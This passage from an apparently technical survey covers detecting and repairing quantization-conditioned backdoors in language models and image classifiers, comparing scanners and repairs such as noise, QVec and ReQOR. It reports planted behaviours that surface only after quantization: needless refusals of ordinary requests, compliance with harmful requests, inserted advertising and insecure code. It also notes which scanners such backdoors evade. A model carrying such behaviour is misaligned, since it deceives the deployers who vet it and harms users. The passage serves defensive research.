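Detectors do better when they can be trained on other models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes classifiers trained on collections of models already labelled clean or poisoned. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of harmless and poisoned adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Adapters are easier to check than full checkpoints because an adapter file contains only the changes made in fine-tuning, without the rest of what the model has learned.

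Detection results also seem to get worse as models grow. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a study in which adapter detectors' scores fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. A score of 1 means the detector ranked every poisoned adapter above every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector for quantization-conditioned backdoors would also need examples to learn from, which are hard to get. For instance, Liu and Yan did not release their manipulated checkpoints.

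Khilar's own method needs no poisoned examples. It uses the suspect model, the trusted base model from which somebody fine-tuned it, and about five clean fine-tunes of the same base. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's to find what fine-tuning changed.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, calculate how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token.
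3. Do the same for the clean fine-tunes, to find out what is normal for each token.
4. Rank the tokens by how far the suspect departs from normal.

The third step is essential. Fine-tunes of one base model tend to amplify the same tokens whatever they were for, and the raw rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore gives each token $t$ a standard score,

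$$z_t = \frac{a_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $a_t$ is the suspect's value and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation among the clean fine-tunes. For 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger every time. One of these models had a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so this could hardly be luck.

False alarms depended on how closely the suspect model's training matched that of the reference models. When the training recipes differed, the method flagged two of six clean models. After Khilar rescaled each model's changes to a common size, the method flagged none of the six. By the formula for zero events in the previous section, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the statistic can defeat it, and did not test models much larger than a billion parameters.

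The bigger obstacle here is that the method looks for a trigger token. A backdoor activated by quantization alone has no such token, so even a perfect version of the method would miss it.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) combines weight differences with trigger searches, activation measurements and inspection of outputs. The experiments covered 18 checkpoints with 124 million to 31.3 billion parameters. In one manipulated copy of Phi-2, a check on the structure of the weights flagged one of the two changed blocks of weights.

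Inspecting weights may also be unable to catch every backdoor. Khilar reviews cryptographic proofs that, for certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights will detect. These proofs are a good reason not to expect a universal detector. However, they do not cover language models that an attacker has manipulated by fine-tuning, so they do not rule out a useful detector for the attacks described here.

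### Comparing activations inside the two versions

An auditor who has both the full-precision model and its quantized version can compare their internals. The simplest way is to give both the same ordinary prompts and measure how much their activations differ at each layer. Seo and colleagues did this for manipulated models and their clean counterparts. Quantization with LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4 changed activations more in the manipulated models than in the clean ones, although the layers with the largest difference varied from case to case.

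It is hard to tell from these gaps where a problem starts, because errors build up. A layer in the quantized model receives inputs that earlier layers have already altered, so its output may be far from the original even if its own weights rounded almost perfectly. Seo and colleagues avoid this by taking one module at a time (such as a single weight matrix) and giving both versions of it the same input. They call the difference between the outputs the same-state operator discrepancy:

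$$c(x) = f_{\text{full}}(x) - f_{\text{quantized}}(x).$$

The input $x$ is whatever reaches that module while the quantized model is running. If $x_F$ is the input that would have reached it in the full-precision model, the total difference in output splits into two parts:

$$f_{\text{full}}(x_F) - f_{\text{quantized}}(x) = c(x) + \big[f_{\text{full}}(x_F) - f_{\text{full}}(x)\big].$$

The part in brackets comes from earlier modules. Suppose a module multiplies its input by 2.0 at full precision and by 1.9 after quantization. Its input is 10 in the full-precision run but 9 in the quantized run because of earlier errors. The outputs are 20 and 17.1, a difference of 2.9. If both versions receive an input of 9, the outputs are 18 and 17.1, so the module itself accounts for only 0.9 of the difference. The other 2.0 comes from the earlier errors.

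Seo and colleagues took the shared input from the quantized run rather than the full-precision run because the malicious behaviour appears only after quantization, and they wanted to measure each module under the conditions in which it would operate.

They then compared three manipulated models with clean checkpoints of the same models. For each module they collected the discrepancies from many inputs in a matrix and used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which the discrepancies mainly point. If $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value, the share of the total energy in the leading direction is

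$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

A share near 1 means rounding pushes the module's output in nearly the same direction, or its opposite, every time, while a low share means the errors point in many different directions. The table gives averages over the three quantization formats.

| Model and planted behaviour | Size of discrepancy, manipulated ÷ clean | $E_1$, clean | $E_1$, manipulated | Overlap of leading directions |
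|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, inserted content | 1.21 | 0.252 | 0.400 | 0.325 |
| Gemma-2-2B, harmful compliance | 1.17 | 0.224 | 0.321 | 0.321 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, needless refusals | 1.15 | 0.162 | 0.320 | 0.134 |

The overlap is 1 if the clean and manipulated models have the same leading direction and 0 if their leading directions are at right angles. In all three cases, the discrepancies in the manipulated model were somewhat larger and more concentrated, and they pointed mostly in a different direction. The number of directions hardly changed. This makes sense if ordinary rounding errors are largely unrelated to one another while an attacker arranges them to work together.

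Seo and colleagues give neither a threshold for calling a model suspicious nor a false-positive rate. They used the clean checkpoints only to study the effect and assume a real defender would not have one. Without one, a defender cannot calculate the size ratio or the overlap, but could still calculate $E_1$ from the suspect model alone. An $E_1$ threshold of 0.3 would separate the three manipulated models in the table from the three clean ones.

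There is too little evidence to rely on that threshold. It was chosen after seeing the six values it separates, and no false alarms among three clean models is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 63%. The comparison also lacks harmless fine-tunes. If ordinary fine-tuning also concentrates the discrepancies, the measurement would flag many harmless models. None of the three manipulated models was made with the outlier attack, and Seo and colleagues did not evaluate attacks whose effects are weak on ordinary prompts.

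To learn how much $E_1$ normally varies, a deployer with a trusted model from the same family could quantize it and several harmless fine-tunes in the same way as the suspect model, then measure $E_1$ for each. If 20 clean models all had an $E_1$ below a threshold chosen in advance, the deployer could be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate for similar models was below 14%. For now, an unusually high $E_1$ is a reason to test the model further. Seo and colleagues used the discrepancies in ReQOR, a method for repairing quantized models, and not for detection.

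### Scanners for image classifiers

Most backdoor scanners look for an input trigger. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested how well five defences detect an ordinary backdoor once a model has been quantized. The trigger was a small white square in the corner of an image, which made the classifier choose a particular category. The backdoor worked at every precision, so it was not quantization-conditioned.

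Neural Cleanse, the scanner that Ma and colleagues also tried, searches for the smallest change to an image that will make the classifier choose a given category. It does this for every category and raises an alarm if one needs a much smaller change than the rest. The other four defences look for different signs:

- Activation Clustering checks whether the activations for one category fall into two separate groups.
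- Spectral Signatures looks for images whose activations are outliers.
- STRIP blends an image with others and checks whether the classifier stays unusually certain of its answer.
- Fine-Pruning looks for neurons that stay inactive on ordinary images.

Pandey and Ye trained one network, ResNet-18, on each of two datasets: CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which has 43 kinds of German traffic sign.

| Dataset and format | Neural Cleanse | Other four defences | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success rate |
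|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32-bit | Detected | Missed | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8-bit | Missed | Missed | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 4-bit | Missed | Missed | 52.7% | 91.0% |
| GTSRB, 32-bit | Detected | Missed | 96.0% | 99.4% |
| GTSRB, 8-bit | Missed | Missed | 96.0% | 99.4% |
| GTSRB, 4-bit | Detected | Missed | 95.6% | 99.3% |

Detection fell from 20% at full precision to 0% at 8 bits, while the backdoor worked as well as before. There were only ten tests at each precision, and the whole drop comes from one scanner, which detected the backdoor in two models at full precision but not at 8 bits. The study covers one attack, one network design and two datasets of small images, and reports no false-positive rates.

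The other four defences failed even at full precision, so their results can't be used to measure the effect of quantization. Pandey and Ye attribute the failures partly to the use of standard settings. The test design may also have contributed, because it gave the defences only clean images. Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and STRIP are meant to pick out poisoned images from a mixture, and there may have been none to find.

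The failure of Neural Cleanse at 8 bits also looks odd. For the CIFAR-10 model at full precision, the attacker's category stood out because it needed a change of size 215.6, well below the median of 282.1. At 8 bits, the search returned 27.9 for every category. Pandey and Ye suggest that rounding leaves the search with too little information about which direction to take. However, identical results for all ten categories may mean that the search was not working at all. The search relies on gradients, which show how a small change in the image would affect the output, and software built for running 8-bit models often does not provide them. Pandey and Ye also used PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which normally does not quantize convolutional layers, and ResNet-18 consists almost entirely of these. Much of the supposedly 8-bit network may therefore have stayed at full precision.

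The 4-bit test partly supports this explanation. Pandey and Ye rounded the weights but stored the results as 32-bit numbers, so gradients were available, and Neural Cleanse caught the traffic-sign backdoor. It failed on the 4-bit CIFAR-10 model, probably because rounding had badly damaged that model. A deployer who wants to use a gradient-based scanner should try quantizing the model, converting the rounded weights back to 32-bit numbers, and scanning the result. This keeps the effect of rounding but lets the scanner work normally.

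Pandey and Ye advise running backdoor defences before quantization, which is sensible for ordinary backdoors because they are present at full precision. A quantization-conditioned backdoor is inactive at that point, so a deployer also has to scan the quantized weights. That scan may still miss it. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoors in more than half of Ma and colleagues' quantized models, even though those backdoors had an input trigger.

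### Scanners for language models

It is much harder to search for a trigger in text, because a phrase of only three tokens can take trillions of forms. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, reduce the search by getting the model to reveal its own training data. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Prompt the model with only the marker that opens the user's turn, and collect 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Backdoored models often repeat examples from the data that planted the backdoor.
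2. Find strings that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. Put pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and look for signs of a trigger. The signs are that the model pays little attention to the trigger while reading the rest of the prompt, becomes unusually certain of its next words, and departs from its normal answer.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them substantially changes what the model writes.

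The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed phrase, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Among versions of Llama-3.1-8B backdoored to produce a fixed phrase, it detected 83%, compared with 77% for an earlier scanner, BAIT, and 42% for another, ICLScan, which must be given the planted behaviour in advance.

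Bullwinkel and colleagues used 8-bit and 4-bit formats only in some of the fine-tuning that planted the backdoors, and did not test whether quantizing a finished model affects detection. They also assumed that every backdoor has an input trigger. The last step of their method compares a model's answers with and without a candidate trigger. A quantized model that advertises a product in most of its answers could pass, because it would advertise with or without the trigger. The first step might still be useful, since a quantized model could reveal the data that trained it to advertise, but this is untested.

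False alarms are a particular problem for trigger searches. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which proposes a scanner for language models used as classifiers, notes that even a clean model can link some features strongly to a category. In a film review classifier, for example, the word "masterpiece" may push almost any review towards "positive", much as a trigger would. *CSO-LLM* therefore excludes words typical of the category before searching. It also warns that a scanner can miss a backdoor planted with only a few poisoned examples, because the trigger leaves a weaker signal.

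Even a low false-alarm rate matters when few models are malicious. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 88% of backdoored models but also flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, it would correctly flag 88 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. Seeing no false alarms on 13 clean models does not rule out a false-alarm rate of 5%, or even 20%. A deployer who gets an alarm should try the scanner's suggested trigger on the model.

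Trigger scanners are still worth running on a quantized model, because some quantization-conditioned backdoors also need an input trigger. Most of the image backdoors described earlier needed one, as did those that Liu and Yan planted in agents. Liu and Yan recommend comparing the model's behaviour at full precision and in each quantized format, and say that this works best alongside a search for triggers. If a scanner finds a possible trigger phrase in the quantized model, the deployer can try it on the full-precision version too. A phrase that reliably sets off a specific harmful action only in the quantized model would be much stronger evidence of tampering than any weight or activation statistic published so far.

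## Repairing a suspect model when quantizing it

None of the checks described so far can prove that a quantized model is clean. A deployer may therefore want to treat the weights in a way that would disable any quantization-conditioned backdoor. Several published repairs of this kind rely on the fact that the malicious behaviour depends on the combined effect of many small rounding errors, and often disappears when enough of those errors change. All of these repairs need the full-precision checkpoint, so they can't help someone who has only a quantized file.

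### Adding noise before rounding

The simplest repair is to add a small random number to every weight before quantization. The numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, so about two thirds lie between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$. This requires no data or special quantizer, and the resulting model is no larger or slower than one quantized without the added noise.

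Ma and colleagues had shown that noise could disable backdoors in image classifiers. Egashira and colleagues then tried adding noise to their manipulated Phi-2, which wrote insecure code after 8-bit quantization.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Secure code, full precision | Secure code, LLM.int8() | HumanEval, LLM.int8() | TruthfulQA, LLM.int8() |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 18.5% | 43.6 | 36.9 |
| 0.0001 | 97.9% | 32.6% | 47.0 | 37.3 |
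| 0.001 | 98.4% | 97.5% | 47.8 | 39.7 |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 98.8% | 13.8 | 17.7 |

Noise of 0.001 removed almost all the insecure code and slightly improved the 8-bit model's other scores. Noise of 0.0001 left most of the insecure code in place, and noise of 0.01 destroyed the model's ability to program. The 98.8% in the last row means little, probably because a model that can barely program gives the analyser few vulnerabilities to find.

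The effect of a given amount of noise depends partly on the gap between rounding levels. If the largest weight in a block is 0.1 and the levels are evenly spaced, the gap is about 0.0008 at 8 bits and 0.013 at 4 bits. Noise of 0.001 would move about 70% of the weights to a different level at 8 bits, but only about 6% at 4 bits.

Some results fit this explanation. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* tests noise on several image classifiers, including a ResNet-18 manipulated with an image version of Egashira and colleagues' attack. On that network, noise of 0.001 cut the trigger's success from 97.5% to 6.8% at 8 bits, but only to 31.4% at 4 bits. When the same network was manipulated with Hong and colleagues' attack, the trigger's success at 4 bits stayed at or above 96% at all three noise levels.

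Language models did not follow this pattern. In the same paper, noise of 0.001 reduced the share of a manipulated Gemma-2b's answers that mentioned McDonald's from 92.9% to 2.7% at 8 bits. In both 4-bit formats, the share fell to 0.07%, the same as in the original model, but in NF4 the repair also lowered the model's MMLU score from 38.9 to 30.7.

Egashira and colleagues warned that adding noise might have effects that benchmarks don't show, and asked for careful study before anyone builds it into a quantizer. In Kaya's experiment, random weight errors noticeably changed how often an ordinary model complied with jailbreak prompts, which supports the warning. A deployer who adds noise should therefore repeat the safety tests on the noisy, quantized model.

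### Choosing which weights to round differently

Noise randomly changes how weights are rounded. A more selective defence changes only the weights most likely to matter. Quantizers normally round each weight to the nearest level, but when a weight lies almost midway between two levels, rounding it to the farther one adds little extra error.

In the earlier worked example, block B passed its test at full precision but failed after rounding cut its total to 0.80. Rounding its weight of 0.28 up to 0.4 instead of down to 0.2 increases the error on that weight from 0.08 to 0.12, but it also raises the total to 1.00, so the block passes.

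*Nearest is Not Dearest* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to image classifiers. Its method, EFRAP, learns which weights to round away from the nearest value. It favours weights with large rounding errors, because the backdoor depends on those errors, and tries to keep each layer's activations the same to preserve ordinary accuracy.

*Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024), by the same lead authors, describes a defence that corrects activations. It reports that quantization shifts the activations of backdoor neurons even on ordinary images, and shifts them further on images with the trigger. The method pulls each layer's activations back towards the full-precision values. Because the defender does not have the trigger, the method estimates the trigger's effect from statistics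 stored in the full-precision network's batch-normalization layers. Image classifiers often have such layers, but current language models generally don't, so this estimation step would not carry over to them directly.

Another obstacle to using either method on language models is that both are designed for a network that processes one fixed image, as Seo and colleagues point out. A language model uses each word it writes as input for the next, so small differences accumulate over an answer.

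QuantGuard, the method in *Breaking the Rounding Trap* (2026), is a form of learned rounding for language models. It optimises whether each weight is rounded up or down, trying to keep the model's outputs consistent and penalising moves far from the original values. In their tests of QuantGuard, Seo and colleagues gave it 1,000 ordinary examples, as in the original study. The optimisation uses gradients, as training does, so it takes more computing than adding noise. The finished model is no larger than any other model in the same format.

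FlipGuard comes from the same team as QuantGuard and needs no gradients. According to Seo and colleagues, it modifies the weights with the highest rounding errors and uses the attack success rate to choose its final settings. A defender who does not know what the attack does cannot measure that rate.

### Subtracting the quantization shift

QVec, the method proposed in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, quantizes the model twice. The first time shows how far each weight moves,

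$$\delta = Q(W) - W,$$

where $W$ stands for the full-precision weights and $Q(W)$ for the quantized ones. QVec then moves the full-precision weights a fraction $\alpha$ of that distance in the opposite direction and quantizes the result:

$$W' = W - \alpha\delta, \qquad \text{deployed model} = Q(W').$$

The idea comes from research on editing models by adding and subtracting differences between their weights. If the shift $\delta$ turns a benign model into a malicious one, subtracting part of $\delta$ beforehand should counteract the change.

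In Block B, rounding the weight 0.28 to 0.2 changed it by −0.08. With $\alpha = 0.3$, QVec raises the original weight to 0.304, which rounds to 0.4. The other three weights round as before, so the total is again 1.00 and the block passes.

With evenly spaced levels, QVec multiplies each weight's distance from its rounded value by $1+\alpha$, so only weights that were already far from their rounded values move to a new level. If weights lie at random positions between levels, the fraction that moves is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, or about 23% when $\alpha = 0.3$. In practice, QVec therefore works much like EFRAP, since both change the rounding of weights with large rounding errors.

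One experiment in the paper suggests that this targeting helps. Shuffling the values of $\delta$ within each layer, which kept the size of the correction but changed its direction, made the correction less effective. The shuffled correction worked best at an $\alpha$ of about 0.8, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for the original.

The paper also compares QVec with the image defences. The table gives trigger success, with ordinary accuracy in brackets. The noise column uses the noise level, out of three, that gave the best balance. The QVec column gives results under the requirement that the model keep at least 95% of its accuracy.

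| Network, data and format | Attack | No defence | Noise | EFRAP | Activation correction | QVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8-bit | Hong and colleagues | 98.2% (90.2%) | 25.6% (92.2%) | 23.9% (93.2%) | 9.2% (93.4%) | 0.1% (88.8%) |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10, 8-bit | Hong and colleagues | 96.6% (88.4%) | 46.9% (91.5%) | 47.5% (91.4%) | 9.7% (92.3%) | 0.3% (88.2%) |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10, 4-bit | Hong and colleagues | 97.9% (67.9%) | 93.3% (71.1%) | 1.5% (85.1%) | 1.3% (85.5%) | 11.1% (79.6%) |
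| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet, 4-bit | Egashira and colleagues, image version | 98.2% (32.6%) | 25.1% (27.5%) | 38.6% (19.5%) | 36.7% (20.4%) | 12.9% (31.0%) |

QVec did best in three of these four cases, but in both 4-bit cases the trigger still worked more than 10% of the time. QVec can also fail to find a usable setting. On a 4-bit ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, no value of $\alpha$ kept 98% of the accuracy, so the procedure fell back to $\alpha = 0$, which left the model unrepaired and the trigger working 96.6% of the time.

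For language models, the paper compares QVec only with noise. Both nearly eliminated Gemma-2b's mentions of McDonald's. In FP4, noise lowered the rate of needless refusals from 60.7% to 3.7%, while QVec lowered it to 10.3%.

QVec's advantage over noise on insecure code is harder to interpret. In LLM.int8(), QVec raised StarCoder-1b's share of secure code from 2.7% to 77%, while noise raised it to 48.4%. The manipulated model produced secure code only 49% of the time at full precision, so noise restored almost all of what rounding had changed, though the paper counts its lower score as a weakness. QVec appears to have pushed the model well past its full-precision behaviour, which helped here but could be harmful with another behaviour.

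### Restoring full-precision computation with ReQOR

ReQOR, by Seo and colleagues, leaves the rounded weights alone and adds a small correction that runs beside them. It uses the same-state discrepancy described earlier, $c(x) = f_F(x) - f_Q(x)$, where $f_F$ and $f_Q$ are a module's full-precision and quantized versions. The procedure is:

1. Run the quantized model on 50 ordinary prompts, let it write up to 16 tokens for each, and record the inputs that reach every module.
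2. Calculate $c(x)$ for each recorded input. Each result is a row of numbers, one for each output of the module. Stack these rows to form a matrix $C$.
3. Apply singular value decomposition, $C = U\Sigma V^{\top}$. The columns of $V$ are directions in the module's output, and the singular values in $\Sigma$ show how much of the discrepancy lies along each one. Keep the $r$ directions with the largest singular values as the columns of a matrix $B$.
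4. Restore the full-precision computation along those directions.

For any input $z$ that the module receives in service, the repaired output is

$$f_{\text{repaired}}(z) = f_Q(z) + \big[f_F(z) - f_Q(z)\big]BB^{\top}.$$

$B^{\top}$ is $B$ with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying by $BB^{\top}$ keeps the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions and discards the rest. The rank of the repair, $r$, is the number of chosen directions.

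Suppose a module has two outputs. For some input, the full-precision version gives (5.2, 4.6) and the quantized version gives (2, 1), so the difference is (3.2, 3.6). If the one chosen direction is (0.6, 0.8), the part of the difference along it is (2.88, 3.84). Adding that part to the quantized output gives a repaired output of (4.88, 4.84). The repair reduces the distance to the full-precision output from about 4.8 to 0.4.

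The formula seems to require the full-precision module in service, which would defeat the purpose of quantization. ReQOR avoids this because the modules it repairs are linear: each multiplies its input by a weight matrix and may add a constant called a bias. With weights $W_F$ and $W_Q$ and biases $b_F$ and $b_Q$ for the two versions, the same repair is

$$f_{\text{repaired}}(z) = f_Q(z) + (zK + \beta)B^{\top},$$

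where $K = (W_F - W_Q)^{\top}B$ and $\beta = (b_F - b_Q)B$. The defender calculates $K$, $\beta$ and $B$ once, then deploys them with the quantized model as an adapter. This takes no training and no examples of the attack.

In three manipulated models, restoring just one direction of the discrepancy in each module reduced attack success to zero in LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4. The choice of direction matters much more than the number of directions restored. In one of these models, restoring 32 directions picked at random from the same discrepancies lowered attack success only from 76.4% to 64.3%. This fits Seo and colleagues' finding that the discrepancies in manipulated models are unusually concentrated in one direction.

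The quantized model should generate the calibration inputs. When Seo and colleagues used calibration text generated by the full-precision model instead, the one-direction repair left attack success as high as 12.7%.

Like ReQOR, the existing tools QERA and EoRA add small corrections to quantized models, but they were designed to recover lost quality rather than for security. Seo and colleagues prove that all three methods calculate the same correction when they use the same inputs and rank, under certain mathematical conditions. In a one-direction test on Gemma-2-2B, the exact version of QERA also reduced attack success to zero when it used the quantized model's own inputs. EoRA left 8%, and a faster, approximate version of QERA left 42.7%. A deployer who already uses such a tool may be able to adapt it, but should check which version it implements.

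At rank 32, the repair increased the models' average size from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB, or about 3.2%. It also adds a little arithmetic to every module. Restoring all the directions seen during calibration, which Seo and colleagues call full-span repair, increased the average size to 4.90 GiB. The same models took 9.74 GiB at 32 bits and would take about half that, 4.87 GiB, at 16 bits. Anyone with enough memory for full-span repair could therefore run the 16-bit original and avoid quantization.

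Using fewer calibration prompts makes the full-span repair smaller. For Qwen2.5-3B, using 10 prompts instead of 50 shrank the average adapter from 2,653 to 570 MiB, while attack success stayed below 1%.

### How the methods compare

Seo and colleagues compared ReQOR with its main alternatives on four language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They used three published attacks, each with three behaviours: inserted content, needless refusals and compliance with harmful requests. All three attacks hide the behaviour by adjusting the full-precision weights within the limits set by rounding. The first two columns of figures below cover the 36 combinations of model, attack and behaviour, each averaged over LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4. The MMLU column gives the average change from the undefended quantized models. The last column covers the outlier attack by Zhan and colleagues, which works differently.

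| Method | Average attack success | Highest attack success | Change in MMLU (points) | Success of outlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.4% | 100% | 0 | 68.2% |
| Noise, 0.0001 | 7.4% | 47.6% | +1.5 | Not tested |
| Noise, 0.001 | 1.0% | 10.9% | −0.7 | 58.7% |
| FlipGuard | 6.7% | 33.1% | −1.9 | Not tested |
| QuantGuard | 2.3% | 63.0% | +0.3 | 69.4% |
| QVec | 0.9% | 6.2% | −6.9 | 65.6% |
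| ReQOR, rank 32 | 1.7% | 11.8% | +1.3 | 6.9% |
| ReQOR, full-span | 0.9% | 11.3% | +2.2 | 0.3% |

Noise of 0.001, QVec and full-span ReQOR were about equally effective against the first three attacks. Differences of a point or less between them mean little, because each test used only 150 prompts and clean quantized models also refused up to 3.3% of ordinary requests.

The methods differ more in how they affect the model's other abilities. QVec lowered Gemma-2-2B's MMLU score by 11.4 points, averaged over all the attacks. Some individual drops were much larger. In one attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, QVec stopped the model from complying with harmful requests in NF4, but lowered its MMLU score from 57.9 to 28.3, close to the roughly 25 expected from guessing. ReQOR raised MMLU scores on all four models, as expected of a method that stores extra high-precision numbers to undo rounding errors.

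QuantGuard almost always worked, but its good average obscures a serious failure. One manipulated Gemma-2-2B still complied with 63.0% of harmful requests after the repair, down from 91.7%. Noise of 0.001 and both versions of ReQOR reduced this rate to zero.

ReQOR did worst on needless refusals in Qwen2.5-1.5B, nearly all of them at 8 bits. The quantized model refused 54.7% of ordinary requests before the full-span repair and 30.7% afterwards, while the full-precision checkpoint refused none. Adding noise of 0.001 instead left the rate at 29.3%, QVec reduced it to 3.3%, and QuantGuard reduced it to 1.3%. No method was best in every case, and a deployer can't tell in advance which case they face.

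Only ReQOR worked against the outlier attack. Choosing a different level for a weight does not help when outliers have spread the levels far apart. If the levels are 1 apart, for instance, a weight of 0.05 can become 0 or 1, and 1 is much worse. The noise in these tests was also far too small for gaps this wide. ReQOR's correction is not restricted to the quantizer's levels, so it can restore some of what rounding removed.

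The smaller version of ReQOR, rank-32 repair, did not always restore enough to stop an attack. On Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model in the study, the outlier attack still worked 22.0% of the time in NF4 and 28.7% in FP4 after this repair. Full-span repair reduced both rates to 1.3% or less.

A deployer who cannot tell which models are malicious would have to repair clean ones too. The repairs did little damage to the four clean models, which averaged 59.3 on MMLU after ordinary quantization, compared with 60.7 with full-span ReQOR, 59.2 with QuantGuard, 58.8 with QVec, 58.4 with noise and 57.6 with FlipGuard.

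### Choosing settings without seeing the attack

QVec assumes that the defender does not know the trigger or the attacker's goal. Yet its procedure selects, from the values of $\alpha$ that preserve accuracy, the one with the lowest attack success. A defender who could measure attack success would already know that the model was malicious, and would do better to discard it. Without that measurement, the defender can still rule out values that reduce accuracy too much, but cannot tell which of the remaining values to use.

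Seo and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing $\alpha$ at 0.3 for QVec and the corresponding setting at 15% for FlipGuard, both taken from the original studies. This realistically tests what a defender could do without information about the attack. It may also understate QVec's performance, because QVec's own search would have rejected a setting that lowered accuracy by 11 points, although a gentler setting might have left more of the backdoor working.

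They make the same criticism of noise, because 0.0001 is often too little and 0.01 ruins the model. The problem seems less serious for noise, since a defender could use the largest amount that leaves benchmark scores nearly unchanged, without knowing the attack. Among the levels tested on Phi-2, this rule would have picked 0.001, the one that worked. Nobody has tested the rule more widely, and it could not have helped with the 4-bit ResNet-18, where every noise level failed.

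QuantGuard and ReQOR do not use attack success to choose their settings. Seo and colleagues took the rank of 32 from an earlier study and did not tune it. But the choice of calibration prompts can affect the result. For one manipulated Gemma-2-2B, harmful compliance after rank-32 repair was 4.7% when the calibration data was everyday conversations and 10.9% when it was programming problems. With full-span repair, it stayed between 1.3% and 1.7% for every kind of data they tried. A deployer using rank-32 repair should probably calibrate on a mixture of prompts like those the service will receive.

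### Problems that remain after repair

A repair that moves a model back towards full precision also preserves whatever is wrong at full precision. In one of Seo and colleagues' manipulated Gemma-2-2B checkpoints, the attack had failed to hide the harmful behaviour. The checkpoint complied with 66.7% of harmful requests before quantization and 70.7% after 8-bit quantization and full-span repair. They left it out of their averages because the original was not benign. It also scored about 25 on MMLU, so nobody would have wanted to deploy it, but an ordinary backdoor in a capable model would survive repair in the same way.

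The QVec paper likewise does not claim to remove ordinary backdoors. Yang (2026), in *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, says defences designed for quantization-conditioned backdoors are hard to extend to ordinary ones, and proposes a method intended for both. Until such a method is well tested, a deployer should check the full-precision model for harmful behaviour and input triggers before trying to repair its quantized version.

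Whether a repair works also depends on how the backdoor got into the model. The QVec paper excludes cases in which the attacker controls the quantization software, since a repair cannot be trusted if the program that rounds the weights is malicious. If the weights stay the same and only the hardware or compiler changes, QVec has no shift to subtract and ReQOR has no discrepancy to restore, although adding noise could still have an effect.

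There is little evidence about attackers who know which defence they face. The QVec paper tests one such attack. On an image classifier, QVec reduced the trigger's success from 91.9% to 8.0% at 8 bits and from 50.1% to 20.3% at 4 bits. In the 8-bit case, the attack itself cut the model's ordinary accuracy from 90.2% to 61.2%. On Gemma-2b, QVec lowered mentions of McDonald's from 89.7% to 0.3%, and the attack reduced the model's quality much less. These results cover only one strategy, devised by QVec's own developers, who wanted the defence to succeed. The outlier attack by Zhan and colleagues was not designed specifically against QVec, yet QVec barely weakened it.

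The activation-correction study also reports resistance to attackers who know the method, but only for image classifiers. Seo and colleagues did not test ReQOR against an attacker who had prepared for it, and say this remains to be done.

These comparisons have not been independently checked. The QVec paper compared its method with EFRAP and activation correction, and the ReQOR paper compared its method with QVec, QuantGuard and FlipGuard. Each paper's own method performed well. Their language-model experiments covered only LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, which all use simple rounding. Published attacks also work on GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF formats, but neither paper tested the repairs on those. Seo and colleagues did not test insecure code either.

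Rank-32 ReQOR is a reasonable precaution for a deployer who uses one of the three tested formats and has no particular reason to suspect the model. It uses little memory and was the only small repair that substantially weakened the outlier attack. Noise of about 0.001 is easier to apply and did nearly as well against the other attacks. Either repair produces a new model, which needs its own entry in the deployment record and its own safety tests. If a comparison or scan has already shown strong signs of tampering, using a different checkpoint is safer than repairing the suspect one.

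## Checking for behaviour that depends on hardware or compiler

Quantization changes the weights, so a deployer can compare a quantized model with its original. To check for a platform-triggered backdoor, which leaves the weights unchanged, the deployer has to run the same file on different inference stacks and compare the model's behaviour. The deployer also needs to know roughly how much behaviour normally differs between stacks.

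### Why identical weights give different results

Computers round after nearly every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It adds 0.4 to 100, gets 100.4 and rounds this to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Möller and colleagues summed the squares of a matrix of 10,000 numbers, all equal to 0.01, on two NVIDIA data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). The exact answer is 1, but the A100 gave 0.99999994 and the newer H100 gave 0.99999905. Neighbouring 32-bit values just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so the A100's result was one step from the exact answer and the H100's was sixteen steps away.

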